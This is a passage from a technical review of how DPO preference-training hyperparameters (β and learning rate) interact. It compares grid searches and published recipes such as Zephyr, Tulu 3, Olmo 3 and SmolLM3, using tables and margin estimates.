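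The one-pair model for Adam, u + e^u − 1 = 2cβt, reproduces this pattern well. The only constant to set is ct, the margin that a run would gain without saturation. Setting ct to 4.8 at a learning rate of 5e-6 gives the two similar cells the same margin, and the model then predicts the margins in all the other cells. The next table lists the measured improvement over the starting model, averaged over the five tasks, followed by the predicted margin. Both are percentages of their values in the top left cell.

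| Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 100 / 100 | 66 / 71 | 60 / 56 |
| 5e-6 | 62 / 56 | 43 / 45 | 35 / 38 |
| 1e-6 | 11 / 12 | 9 / 12 | 9 / 11 |
| 5e-7 | 7 / 6 | 7 / 6 | 5 / 6 |

The calculation assumes an Adam-type optimizer and an improvement proportional to the margin. Xiong and colleagues also print the loss without the reference model. The close match therefore suggests, but does not prove, that saturation is the cause. The grid has no single best cell because greater improvement comes with lower similarity.

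### The densest grid

The largest study of chat models, by Mahadik and colleagues, used about 11,849 hours of H100 GPU time. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on instruction data from the Olmo 3 project. They then ran DPO with AdamW for one pass over Dolci, the project's preference dataset. With 258,622 training pairs and a batch size of 128, a run took about 2,031 steps.

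Mahadik and colleagues trained every model with the same nine combinations, pairing learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. For the Qwen3 models, they added one to nine more combinations, depending on model size. They also trained three Llama models with the basic nine.

They tested the finished models on four chat benchmarks, where a language model judges the answers, and on seven static benchmarks with automatic scoring, which cover mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and similar abilities. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations from the grid's average, then averaged the results.

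The choice of settings mattered more than the decision to use DPO. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, so the best model would win about 84.5 percent of comparisons with the worst. The best combination gained 176 points over the starting model, while the worst lost roughly 120.

The table shows the winning learning rate and β for each model.

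| Model | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 1e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 4e-7, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
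| Llama 3.2 3B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1e-6, 0.02 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 4e-6, 0.02 |

The best learning rate depends heavily on what the model is for. For Qwen3 8B, the best rate for static benchmarks is ten times the best rate for chat. The choice of judge matters less. A second judge model ranked the nine shared combinations almost identically for every Qwen3 model except the smallest, where the two judges tended to disagree.

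Of the 24 winners, 23 have a learning rate or a β at the edge of its tested range. The exception is the chat winner for Qwen3 1.7B, though its learning rate of 4e-6 was the highest tested with β = 0.02. Most winners have β = 0.01, the lowest value in any of the grids, so a smaller β might have done better.

The winning settings also provide less evidence about β than they appear to in the table. At 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues tested the winning chat rate of 4e-7 only with β = 0.01, so the result doesn't show whether 0.01 beats 0.02 at that rate. Every winner at 8e-6 was likewise the only β tested at that rate. In the 8B and 14B grids, they tested 4e-7 with all three values of β.

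Finding the best β separately at each learning rate would test the interaction directly. Mahadik and colleagues have released the scores for every combination, so this test needs no new training. In the one-pair model, if each step at a learning rate of 1e-6 would raise the margin by 0.1 without saturation, then after 2,031 steps the margin is 132 at (learning rate, β) = (1e-6, 0.01), 134 at (2e-6, 0.02) and 103 at (4e-6, 0.04). At the other two corners of the grid, it is 67 at (1e-6, 0.04) and 268 at (4e-6, 0.01). If quality depends mainly on the margin, the model predicts that scores will vary less when the two settings rise together than when one rises and the other falls.

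Each combination had only one training seed, which could obscure such a pattern. Mahadik and colleagues checked how much the winners depend on the choice of benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random sets from the ones they had used. The original chat winner among the nine shared combinations ranked first in 52 to 94 percent of the draws, depending on model size. This check does not measure how much a second training run would differ from the first.

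### Why the best settings reverse between datasets

Mahadik and colleagues reran the nine shared combinations with UltraFeedback as the preference data, starting from the same fine-tuned Qwen3 models. They scored reused settings by their regret, which is 0 for the best of the nine combinations and 1 for the worst.

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci settings on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback settings on Dolci |
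|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best combination of beta and learning rate on each dataset was the worst on the other. Mahadik and colleagues treat this as evidence that the best DPO settings depend on the preference data.

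The runs also differed in length. One pass over UltraFeedback took about 469 steps, against 2,031 for Dolci. Multiplying the peak learning rate by the number of steps gives 1e-6 × 2,031 ≈ 0.0020 for the 8B winner on Dolci and 4e-6 × 469 ≈ 0.0019 for the winner on UltraFeedback. The learning-rate schedules had the same shape, so the learning rate summed over all steps was almost the same in the two winning runs. By this calculation, swapping the settings would make that total about four times too high on Dolci and about four times too low on UltraFeedback.

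Run length probably isn't the whole explanation. The first 600 steps on Dolci already have about twice the total learning rate of a full UltraFeedback run with the same peak. If only the total mattered, the best peak after 600 steps would be near 2e-6, and the ranking of combinations would differ clearly from the final ranking. But at 8B the two rankings had a correlation of 0.76. At 14B, the wider Dolci grid also favoured a rate of 4e-7, for which the product is only 0.0008.

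Run length also doesn't explain the change in β, because a larger β still gives a smaller margin at the same total learning rate. A β of 0.04 could have worked best on UltraFeedback because of noisier labels, easier pairs or chance. Stopping Dolci runs after 469 steps, with the learning rate schedule adjusted to match, would separate the effects of data and run length.

### Reusing settings across model sizes

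Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one would save a lot of computing, but in the Dolci grids, the chat rankings of the nine shared combinations did not carry over from the two smaller models to the three larger ones. Every correlation between the two groups was negative. Rankings did agree within each group, with a correlation of 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and correlations from 0.48 to 0.82 among the three larger models.

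With only nine combinations, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so some of these values are weak evidence on their own. The best settings for the 1.7B model were almost the worst available for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997. The best settings for the 0.6B model had no regret at 1.7B and a regret of 0.287 at 8B, so transferring settings between models closer in size is not always safer.

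The rankings also depended on model family. They had a correlation of −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8B models. Only the rankings for the smallest pair, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, correlated positively, at 0.67.

Mahadik and colleagues also fitted a smooth surface over beta and the learning rate to the chat scores at each Qwen3 size. The estimated best learning rate rises from 0.6B to 1.7B, then falls up to 14B. They use this trend to describe these five models, not as a scaling law. Two of the transfer figures look inconsistent. The same combination, out of nine, scores best at both 8B and 14B, yet the regret of using it at 4B is given as 0.028 in one case and 0.251 in the other.

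### Why the lowest validation loss selects badly

Validation loss was an unreliable guide to the best settings in the Dolci grids, although it takes far less compute to measure than a set of benchmarks. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on static ones. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

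Part of the problem is that DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates within each β. The correlation between a low loss and a high score on all eleven benchmarks was −0.67 at 0.6B, 0.33 at 1.7B, 0.05 at 4B, 0.30 at 8B and 0.67 at 14B. Each ranking covers only a few learning rates, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but they give little reason to trust the loss.

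One likely reason is that a few confident mistakes can add a lot to the loss. A pair with a scaled margin of −5 adds 5.007 to the total, while a pair at +5 adds 0.007, so a model can rank more pairs correctly than another and still have a higher loss. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, weights all pairs equally. On the training data, it ranked the learning rates within each β almost perfectly for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. For the three larger models, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11, so reward accuracy did not rank the learning rates reliably either.

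Both measures use answers already in the dataset, whereas a chat benchmark scores answers that the trained model writes. A wider margin on the dataset's pairs does not necessarily make the model's own answers better.

Before building the grids, Mahadik and colleagues used a search program to find the lowest validation loss, with 20 runs for each Qwen3 size. At 4 billion parameters, the search selected a learning rate of 2.6e-5, 65 times the rate that gave the best chat performance in the later grid. The resulting model ranked first of 19 on static benchmarks but 16th on chat. The search and the grid started from differently fine-tuned models, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a model with low validation loss can do well on static benchmarks and poorly on chat.

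Choosing the model with the largest preference margin carries a similar risk. *The Viscosity of Logic* compared 13 values of β at one learning rate and found a correlation of −0.91 between LLaMA-2-7B's preference margin and its score on a small set of logic questions. *Capability Traps in DPO* also reports that logic ability fell as the preference score rose in one of three models, and it recommends testing several abilities directly.

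*The Viscosity of Logic* also includes a small grid of three learning rates from 1e-5 to 2e-4 and three values of β from 0.006 to 0.02. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score was negative in all nine cells, with one seed per cell. This makes a learning rate that was too low a less likely cause of the poor scores in the main sweep. The negative scores don't show whether β and the learning rate interact, because a score can change considerably and still stay below zero.

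### Partial runs and adaptive search

A short run on the model of interest can be a better guide than a full run on a smaller model. After 600 of the 2,031 Dolci steps, the ranking of settings over all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. At 4B parameters, the settings that led after 600 steps also finished first, while the settings from the 1.7B model finished almost last.

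No single stopping point is safe for every run, though. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's chat ranking after 96 steps had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but by step 144 the correlation had reached 0.72. A very early comparison may also favour fast settings, since a high learning rate produces large margins sooner and a run with a low rate may need more time. Mahadik and colleagues use early scores to decide which runs to train further, and do not propose a fixed stopping point.

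Adaptive search programs automate such decisions. Some use the results of completed runs to choose the next learning rate and β, while others stop weak runs early. Mahadik and colleagues used simulation to compare four such programs with random search. They fitted four interpolation models to the grid results and let each program search between the tested points.

The most consistent program was CQR, which predicts the score of an untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. With a budget of about 16 full runs, it beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on the chat benchmarks, depending on the interpolation model. The benefit varied with model size. In one set of simulations, CQR gained 0.20 at 8B and almost nothing at 1.7B, while a program that stops weak runs early gained 0.29 at 14B. With a budget of only two full runs, none of the programs differed detectably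 from random search.

Sixteen runs use about as much compute as the full 15-cell grid for Qwen3 8B, so adaptive search does not necessarily save compute over a small grid, but it can test values between the grid points. The simulations could not search outside the tested ranges, where many of the best settings may lie.

### Comparing methods after tuning both settings

A joint search can also change which training method looks best. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with seven related losses on Llama and Mistral models. For most methods, they tested at least six values of β with up to four learning rates each, from 3e-7 to 1e-6. They kept the best learning rate for each β, then plotted each resulting model's answer quality against its KL divergence from the reference model.

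Plotting only the best score across learning rates for each β makes a low score less likely to reflect an unsuitable learning rate. However, neighbouring points can then differ in both settings, so the curve does not show the effect of β alone. The plot also leaves out the runs with other learning rates, which are needed to see whether the best β changes. Keeping the best of several noisy scores slightly inflates each point, particularly for methods with more runs.

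Tuning β had a large effect on ORPO and ASFT, two losses that originally had no such coefficient. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one, with β = 1 reproducing the original loss for comparing answers. Their baseline was that version at its best learning rate. On summaries of Reddit posts, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 percentage points and ASFT's by 43.4. ASFT's tuned win rate was 87.2 percent, which implies about 44 percent before tuning. DPO scored 91.2 percent on the same task, so much of ASFT's apparent weakness came from an unsuitable β.

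After tuning, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90 and 93 percent on this task. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise losses, which compare the scores of the two answers as DPO does, still scored higher than all four pointwise losses, which score each answer separately. The pairwise losses won between 19.0 and 21.5 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while the pointwise losses won between 13.5 and 17.3 percent. The differences within the pairwise group were small relative to the uncertainty of about two points on each score.

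Gorbatovski and colleagues did not tune every method equally thoroughly. At 8B, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference model, yet it had the highest Arena-Hard score at that size. For DPO and IPO on the Llama models, they left out a learning rate of 3e-7 because results had worsened as the rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7.

| Model and data | Learning rate | β |
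|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 7e-7 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 1e-6 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 1e-6 | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 3e-7 | 0.005 |

All four values of β lie inside the tested range of 0.001 to 0.1. Two of them are below 0.01, which supports the suspicion that the Dolci grids did not go low enough. The best learning rates are less certain, because all three UltraFeedback winners lie at an edge of their range.

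On UltraFeedback, the best β for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, while Mahadik and colleagues found 0.04 for Qwen3 8B. Both groups trained for one pass with a batch size of 128, but the highest learning rate in the Llama search was the lowest in the Qwen3 search. If each step at 1e-6 would again raise the margin by 0.1, the one-pair model gives a final margin of about 46 for the best Llama settings and 65 for the best Qwen3 settings. Combining the best Llama β with the best Qwen3 learning rate would give 166. The thirteenfold difference in β could therefore largely reflect the learning rates each group tested.

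The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups used different models, fine-tuning data and benchmarks. Mistral 7B also did best with a small β at the lowest learning rate, and the same calculation gives a margin of only about 14 for that setting. The best distance from the reference model probably differs between models, so no single target margin will suit them all.

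## What Zephyr, Tulu and later open recipes searched and chose

Teams that release a DPO-trained model usually publish its β and learning rate, but often don't describe the search that produced them. In his lecture on DPO, Lambert credits Zephyr-Beta and Tulu 2, both from the fall of 2023, with enabling later research. The Tulu 2 team took its settings from Zephyr, and several later recipes are based on the same values.

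### Zephyr and the recipes that copied it

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic chat data and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They used AdamW without weight decay, β = 0.1, a batch size of 32 and a peak learning rate of 5e-7, with warm-up over the first tenth of the steps and then linear decay. The β matches the default of Rafailov and colleagues, while the learning rate and batch size are half of theirs.

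Tunstall and colleagues report results for different numbers of passes over the data, but not for other values of β or the learning rate. Lambert, a co-author, discusses a search by the team in the newsletter post mentioned earlier. After one pass of DPO, the model scored 7.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The released model, trained for three passes, scored 7.34, even though its accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect after the first pass. The gain may be partly noise.

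There is also some doubt about β. In *Question*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face's site, eengad asked whether a Gemma model trained with the Zephyr recipe had used β = 0.1. Someone replied that the "original recipe" sets β = 0.01 and linked to a line in the configuration file that Hugging Face released for Zephyr. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't establish which value produced the published model.

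The difference could be large. Three passes over UltraFeedback at a batch size of 32 take about 5,700 steps. For a run of that length, the one-pair model for Adam gives a final margin of about 40 at β = 0.1 and 163 at β = 0.01, assuming, as in the earlier examples, that each step at a learning rate of 1e-6 would raise the margin by 0.1 without saturation.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in the Tulu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate*, that they followed Zephyr's settings. They trained Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for three passes with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7, and were surprised that the same settings worked at every size. Win rates on AlpacaEval, the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2, rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively.

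Scores on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points. A lower learning rate or a larger β might have reduced the losses in the bigger models, but Ivison and colleagues report no search that tested this. Computing time is a likely reason, since the 70B run alone took about seven days on a 512-core TPU.

*OLMo* (2024), which introduced the first of the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, lists the same β, learning rate and three passes for DPO, and attributes them to Tulu 2. The team chose settings for the earlier instruction tuning through small pilot experiments. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also uses β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7 with AdamW, in what it calls the standard DPO pipeline, but with two passes and cosine decay.

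### Dividing log-probabilities by answer length

The next generation of Tulu models has β = 5, which looks fifty times larger than Zephyr's value. The two numbers are on different scales, because Tulu 3 uses length-normalized DPO. This loss divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, written |y|, so the scaled margin becomes

u = β × ([log π(y_w) − log π_ref(y_w)]/|y_w| − [log π(y_l) − log π_ref(y_l)]/|y_l|)

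In ordinary DPO, long answers can produce large margins just because they have many tokens. Dividing by length turns the sums into per-token averages, which is meant to reduce the model's bias towards long answers.

If both answers have 300 tokens, the division can be moved outside the brackets, giving u = (5/300)Δ. β = 5 then has the same effect as an ordinary β of about 0.017, a sixth of Zephyr's published value. The equivalent is 0.05 for two 100-token answers and 0.005 for two 1,000-token answers.

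When the two answers differ in length, no single ordinary β is equivalent. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400, a unit change in log-probability is weighted by 5/200 = 0.025 for the preferred answer and 5/400 = 0.0125 for the rejected one. The table applies these weights to three pairs.

| Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | Ordinary margin Δ | Normalized u at β = 5 | u ÷ Δ |
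|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| −2 | −12 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| −8 | −12 | 4 | −0.05 | −0.0125 |

The first two pairs have the same ordinary margin, but their normalized margins differ by a factor of 2.5. The third pair is correctly ordered under ordinary DPO but wrongly ordered under the normalized loss. Normalization also changes the direction of the gradient because it weights the two answers' gradients differently, and an Adam-type optimizer cannot undo this.

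*SimPO* (2024) also uses large values of β because it divides log-probabilities by answer length. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model, and it subtracts a target margin γ from the scaled difference. The paper recommends β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With 300-token answers, those values of β correspond to coefficients of 0.0067 to 0.0083 on the total log-probabilities.

This conversion accounts for the coefficient but not for the different starting points of SimPO and DPO. For the 100-token pair from the introduction, with log-probabilities of −120 and −115, SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1 starts at u = −1.125 with a logistic weight of 0.75, while DPO starts at 0 with a weight of 0.5. Because SimPO's starting u depends on β, changing β alters the relative weights of its pairs from the first step.

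SimPO has no reference model, so it relies on other limits to keep the trained model near its starting point. The paper lists a small learning rate first among the reasons the KL divergence stays low in practice. It also describes tuning as crucial for every method it compares, and the SimPO team searched learning rates of 3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6 for each one.

In an ablation in the same paper, removing the division by length cut the Mistral base model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 percent. If β is unchanged, removing the division also multiplies the coefficient by the answer length, which could be several hundred. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of length normalization only if the team retuned β after removing the division.

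Later work disagrees about how hard SimPO is to tune. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found SimPO's best settings fairly stable across experiments and recommends β of 1.0 or 1.5, below SimPO's own range. *ξ-DPO* argues that the best β depends strongly on how far apart the answers' scores are, so a robust value is hard to find. The first paper's experiments were limited, so tuning could still be difficult on data with a different spread of scores.

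### How Tulu 3 arrived at a beta of 5

*Tulu 3* (2024) documents a search that used UltraFeedback and an early fine-tuned checkpoint. The team tried several losses and concentrated on length-normalized DPO because only that loss improved on the checkpoint's average benchmark score of 55.7. The table lists the DPO runs, all with a batch size of 32. Its last column gives the margin calculated with the one-pair model for Adam, assuming 300-token answers and the same gain per step as in the Zephyr example.

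| Loss | β | Learning rate | Passes | Average score | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 | 190 |
| Normalized | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 | 128 |
| Normalized | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 | 85 |
| Normalized | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 | 67 |
| Normalized | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Normalized | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 | 46 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 | 40 |

The team varied β, the learning rate and the number of passes, but did not test every combination. With three passes at 5e-7, the score rose with every increase in β up to 15, the highest value tested. Based on those results alone, one would choose β = 15 or higher. But at β = 5, cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised the score by 2.7 points, and training for one pass instead of three raised it by 3.9.

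A larger β, a lower learning rate and fewer passes all reduce how far the model moves, and in these runs all three helped. The predicted margins fit this explanation, since scores improve as the margin falls from 190 to about 65, with no clear trend below that. The two runs with margins of 65 and 67 differ by 1.6 points, which suggests that something besides the margin also affects scores, though a gap that size could be noise.

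The winning combination was the only one with a single pass. The search therefore gives good reason to prefer one pass to three at β = 5, but it doesn't show that β = 5 works better than 2 or 10 with one pass.

It is also weak evidence that length normalization helps. The only ordinary DPO run used Zephyr's settings and three passes, and scored 55.2. Normalized runs with the same number of passes and learning rate scored between 46.8 and 55.7. Testing ordinary DPO with one pass, or with a β near 0.017, would have made a fairer comparison with the winner.

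Zephyr's best chat results came from three passes, whereas Tulu 3's average was better after one. The benchmarks may explain part of the difference, since Tulu 3's average includes mathematics, coding and knowledge. β could also contribute. In the one-pair model, saturation slows the margin's growth at β = 0.1, so going from one pass to three raises it only from 28 to 40. At an equivalent β of 0.017, the same change raises it from 67 to 128.

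For the final 8B model, the team kept β = 5, a learning rate of 5e-7 and one pass over the data, but raised the batch size to 128. The final dataset had 271,409 pairs, about four times the size of UltraFeedback. The run therefore took about 2,120 steps, compared with roughly 1,900 in the winning test, so the learning rate summed over all steps hardly changed.

At 70B, the team lowered the learning rate because developers commonly do so when fine-tuning larger models, then ran a small search on two mixtures of preference data.

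| Learning rate | Average score, first mixture | Average score, final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2e-7 | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5e-7 | 71.12 | not tested |
| 1e-7 | 71.06 | not tested |

The team chose 2e-7. The best learning rate for each mixture was at the edge of the range tested on it. The first mixture looks better at 5e-7, but the final one looks better at 2e-7. The final mixture has about three times as many pairs, so if both runs made one pass with the same batch size, the learning rate summed over all steps was broadly similar despite the final run's lower peak. Run length could therefore explain much of the reversal, as it could for the Dolci and UltraFeedback grids.

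The final 70B run took 19 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, or 1,216 GPU-hours. A fuller search at this size, such as a three-by-three grid of such runs, would have taken nearly 11,000 GPU-hours, almost as many as the whole study by Mahadik and colleagues.

### Olmo 3 kept beta and searched the learning rate

*Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same normalized loss and the same β = 5. The team swept only the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. They had observed that performance on each task rises with more optimization and then falls. The final column below is the peak learning rate times the number of steps, at a batch size of 128.

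| Model | Preference pairs | β | Learning rate | Learning rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 150,000 | 5 | 8e-8 | 0.00009 |
| 32B Think | 200,000 | 5 | 7e-8 | 0.00011 |
| 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 5 | 1e-6 | 0.00203 |

The Think models reason at length before answering, while the Instruct model answers directly. The 7B Instruct and 7B Think runs used the same β, but the Instruct run's total learning rate was about 22 times the Think run's.

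β may hardly have mattered in the Think runs. Suppose the average log-ratio per token grows as fast as in the 300-token example, and the optimizer is of the Adam type. The 7B Think run would then end with a scaled margin of only 0.15 and a logistic weight of 0.46, close to the starting value of 0.5. Halving or doubling β would change little. The same calculation for the Instruct run gives a scaled margin of 1.8, where saturation has begun to slow training.

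This estimate is rough, especially for long reasoning. Both Think runs also used pairs that are easy to tell apart, with preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, so their margins could grow faster than assumed. Still, the estimate may explain why a team could get good results by tuning the learning rate and keeping β fixed.

For the Instruct model, β = 5 corresponds to about 0.017 if answers average 300 tokens. That is within the 0.01 to 0.04 range that Mahadik and colleagues tested on Dolci, and the learning rate equals the lowest of their three shared values. If reasoning answers average 8,000 tokens, the equivalent would be 0.0006.

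The low rates for the Think models have a precedent in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which developed the idea of learning from the contrast between strong and weak answers. Its experiments used the normalized loss, AdamW and one pass over the data, and searched learning rates of 5e-8, 7e-8 and 1e-7 and β values of 5 and 10, near the defaults of earlier work including *Tulu 3*.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also sets the decay rate of Adam's squared-gradient average to 0.95, so the average covers only about the last 20 steps. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses 0.99, or about 100 steps. Two recipes with the same β and learning rate can therefore slow down differently as their pairs saturate, even if both use AdamW.

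### SmolLM3's separate scans

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the preference training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. After comparing several losses, the team chose APO-zero, a variant of DPO that uses separate terms to raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. They then tested different learning rates, β values and dataset sizes.

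The learning-rate scan ran from 1e-7 to 1e-5. Higher rates harmed the extended reasoning mode, while the other mode did best at 5e-6, mainly because of one coding benchmark. The team chose 1e-6. In the β scan, from 0.01 to 0.99, a value of 0.1 scored highest in both modes, and lower values left the model worse than before preference training. The playbook presents the scans separately and doesn't give the learning rate used for the β scan, so the scans provide no evidence about whether the best β changes with the learning rate.

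Hugging Face's playbook says that a lower β keeps the model close to the reference and a higher β lets it fit the preferences more closely. This is the opposite of the usual reading, which Hugging Face's own TRL manual also gives. The playbook concludes from the scan that fitting the preferences helps more than staying near the reference.

Under the usual reading, the same scores support the opposite conclusion, that the models at low β did badly because they moved too far. The damage from high learning rates in the reasoning mode is consistent with this. Measuring each run's KL divergence would settle the question, at least for SmolLM3.

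The playbook also cites Zephyr for the rule of thumb that the best learning rate for preference training is about a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier training on example answers. It recommends scanning rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT rate, but the published recipes vary much more than that.

| Model | SFT learning rate | Preference learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
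| First OLMo 7B | 2e-6 | 5e-7 | 4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2e-5 | 1e-6 | 20 |
| Zephyr 7B | 2e-5 | 5e-7 | 40 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 8e-5 | 1e-6 | 80 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5e-5 | 8e-8 | 625 |

Zephyr's ratio of SFT to DPO learning rate is 40, which is outside the recommended range. Mahadik and colleagues used an SFT rate of 3e-5, and the best DPO rates in their grids for Qwen3 models were about 4 to 75 times smaller. The ratio also depends on incidental choices such as batch size, which was 512 for Zephyr's SFT and 32 for its DPO.

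### What agreement between recipes can show

The next table sets the recipes side by side. A dash means that the published list of preference-training settings does not name the optimizer.

| Model | Loss | Optimizer | β | Learning rate | Passes | Reported search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | AdamW | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | Number of passes |
| Tulu 2, 7B to 70B | DPO | as Zephyr | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | None; took Zephyr's settings |
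| First OLMo 7B | DPO | – | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | None; took Tulu 2's settings |
| Tulu 3 8B | Normalized DPO | – | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | Loss, β, learning rate and passes, not crossed |
| Tulu 3 70B | Normalized DPO | – | 5 | 2e-7 | 1 | Learning rate on two data mixtures |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Normalized DPO | – | 5 | 8e-8 | 1 | Learning rate and dataset size |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Normalized DPO | – | 5 | 7e-8 | 1 | Learning rate and dataset size |
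| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Normalized DPO | – | 5 | 1e-6 | 1 | Learning rate and dataset size |
| SmolLM3 3B | APO-zero | – | 0.1 | 1e-6 | 1 in loss tests | Loss, learning rate, β and dataset size, in separate scans |

None of these teams reports a full grid of β and learning rates. The first three rows agree exactly because they record one choice used three times. Similarly, the Olmo 3 team kept Tulu 3's value of β = 5. The teams also share members. Lambert, for example, is an author of the Zephyr and Tulu 2 papers and the lead author of *Tulu 3*.

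Reuse still provides some evidence. Zephyr's settings gave stable training and better chat scores on two model families and at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so they lie in a fairly wide workable region, though not necessarily near its best point. Teams also rarely publish failed runs, so the published successes probably overstate how reliably a borrowed setting works.

In his book chapter, Lambert writes that the best β depends on the model and the data. If so, people who use the same β for many different models are more likely following habit than finding a shared optimum. The Tulu 3 search supports this. When the team trained a newer checkpoint with the inherited settings of β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7 and three passes over the data, the resulting model's average score was slightly lower than the checkpoint's.

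Teams copy search ranges as well as final values. Pan and colleagues chose their ranges with reference to *SimPO*. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* initially borrowed SimPO's β range for length-normalized DPO, but its further experiments favoured smaller values. Two studies that search the same range can easily both pick a value at its edge, even if a better one lies outside it.

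*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how much the selected learning rate can change when each method is tuned separately. It compares DPO and SimPO with their normalized variants, N-DPO and N-SimPO. For DPO it tests three β values per model, all between 0.01 and 0.3, and for N-DPO and SimPO it tests 0.3, 1 and 3. The table gives the learning rates it selected.

| Starting model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
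|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1e-7 | 3e-7 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3e-7 | 1e-6 | 3e-7 | 1e-6 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 3e-7 | 1e-6 | 1e-7 | 3e-7 |

N-DPO's selected learning rate is about three times DPO's on every model, and the selected rates for OLMo span a factor of ten. A comparison of these methods at Zephyr's rate of 5e-7 would have used a higher rate than DPO's search selected on all three models, and a lower rate than N-DPO's search selected on two of them.

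## Rules for changing the learning rate when beta changes

If a team starts from Zephyr's published settings, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7, and lowers β to 0.01, one published formula would raise the learning rate tenfold, while the manual of a popular training library would lower it. Other researchers keep the learning rate fixed, rewrite the loss, or search over both β and the learning rate.

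### Raising the rate as beta falls

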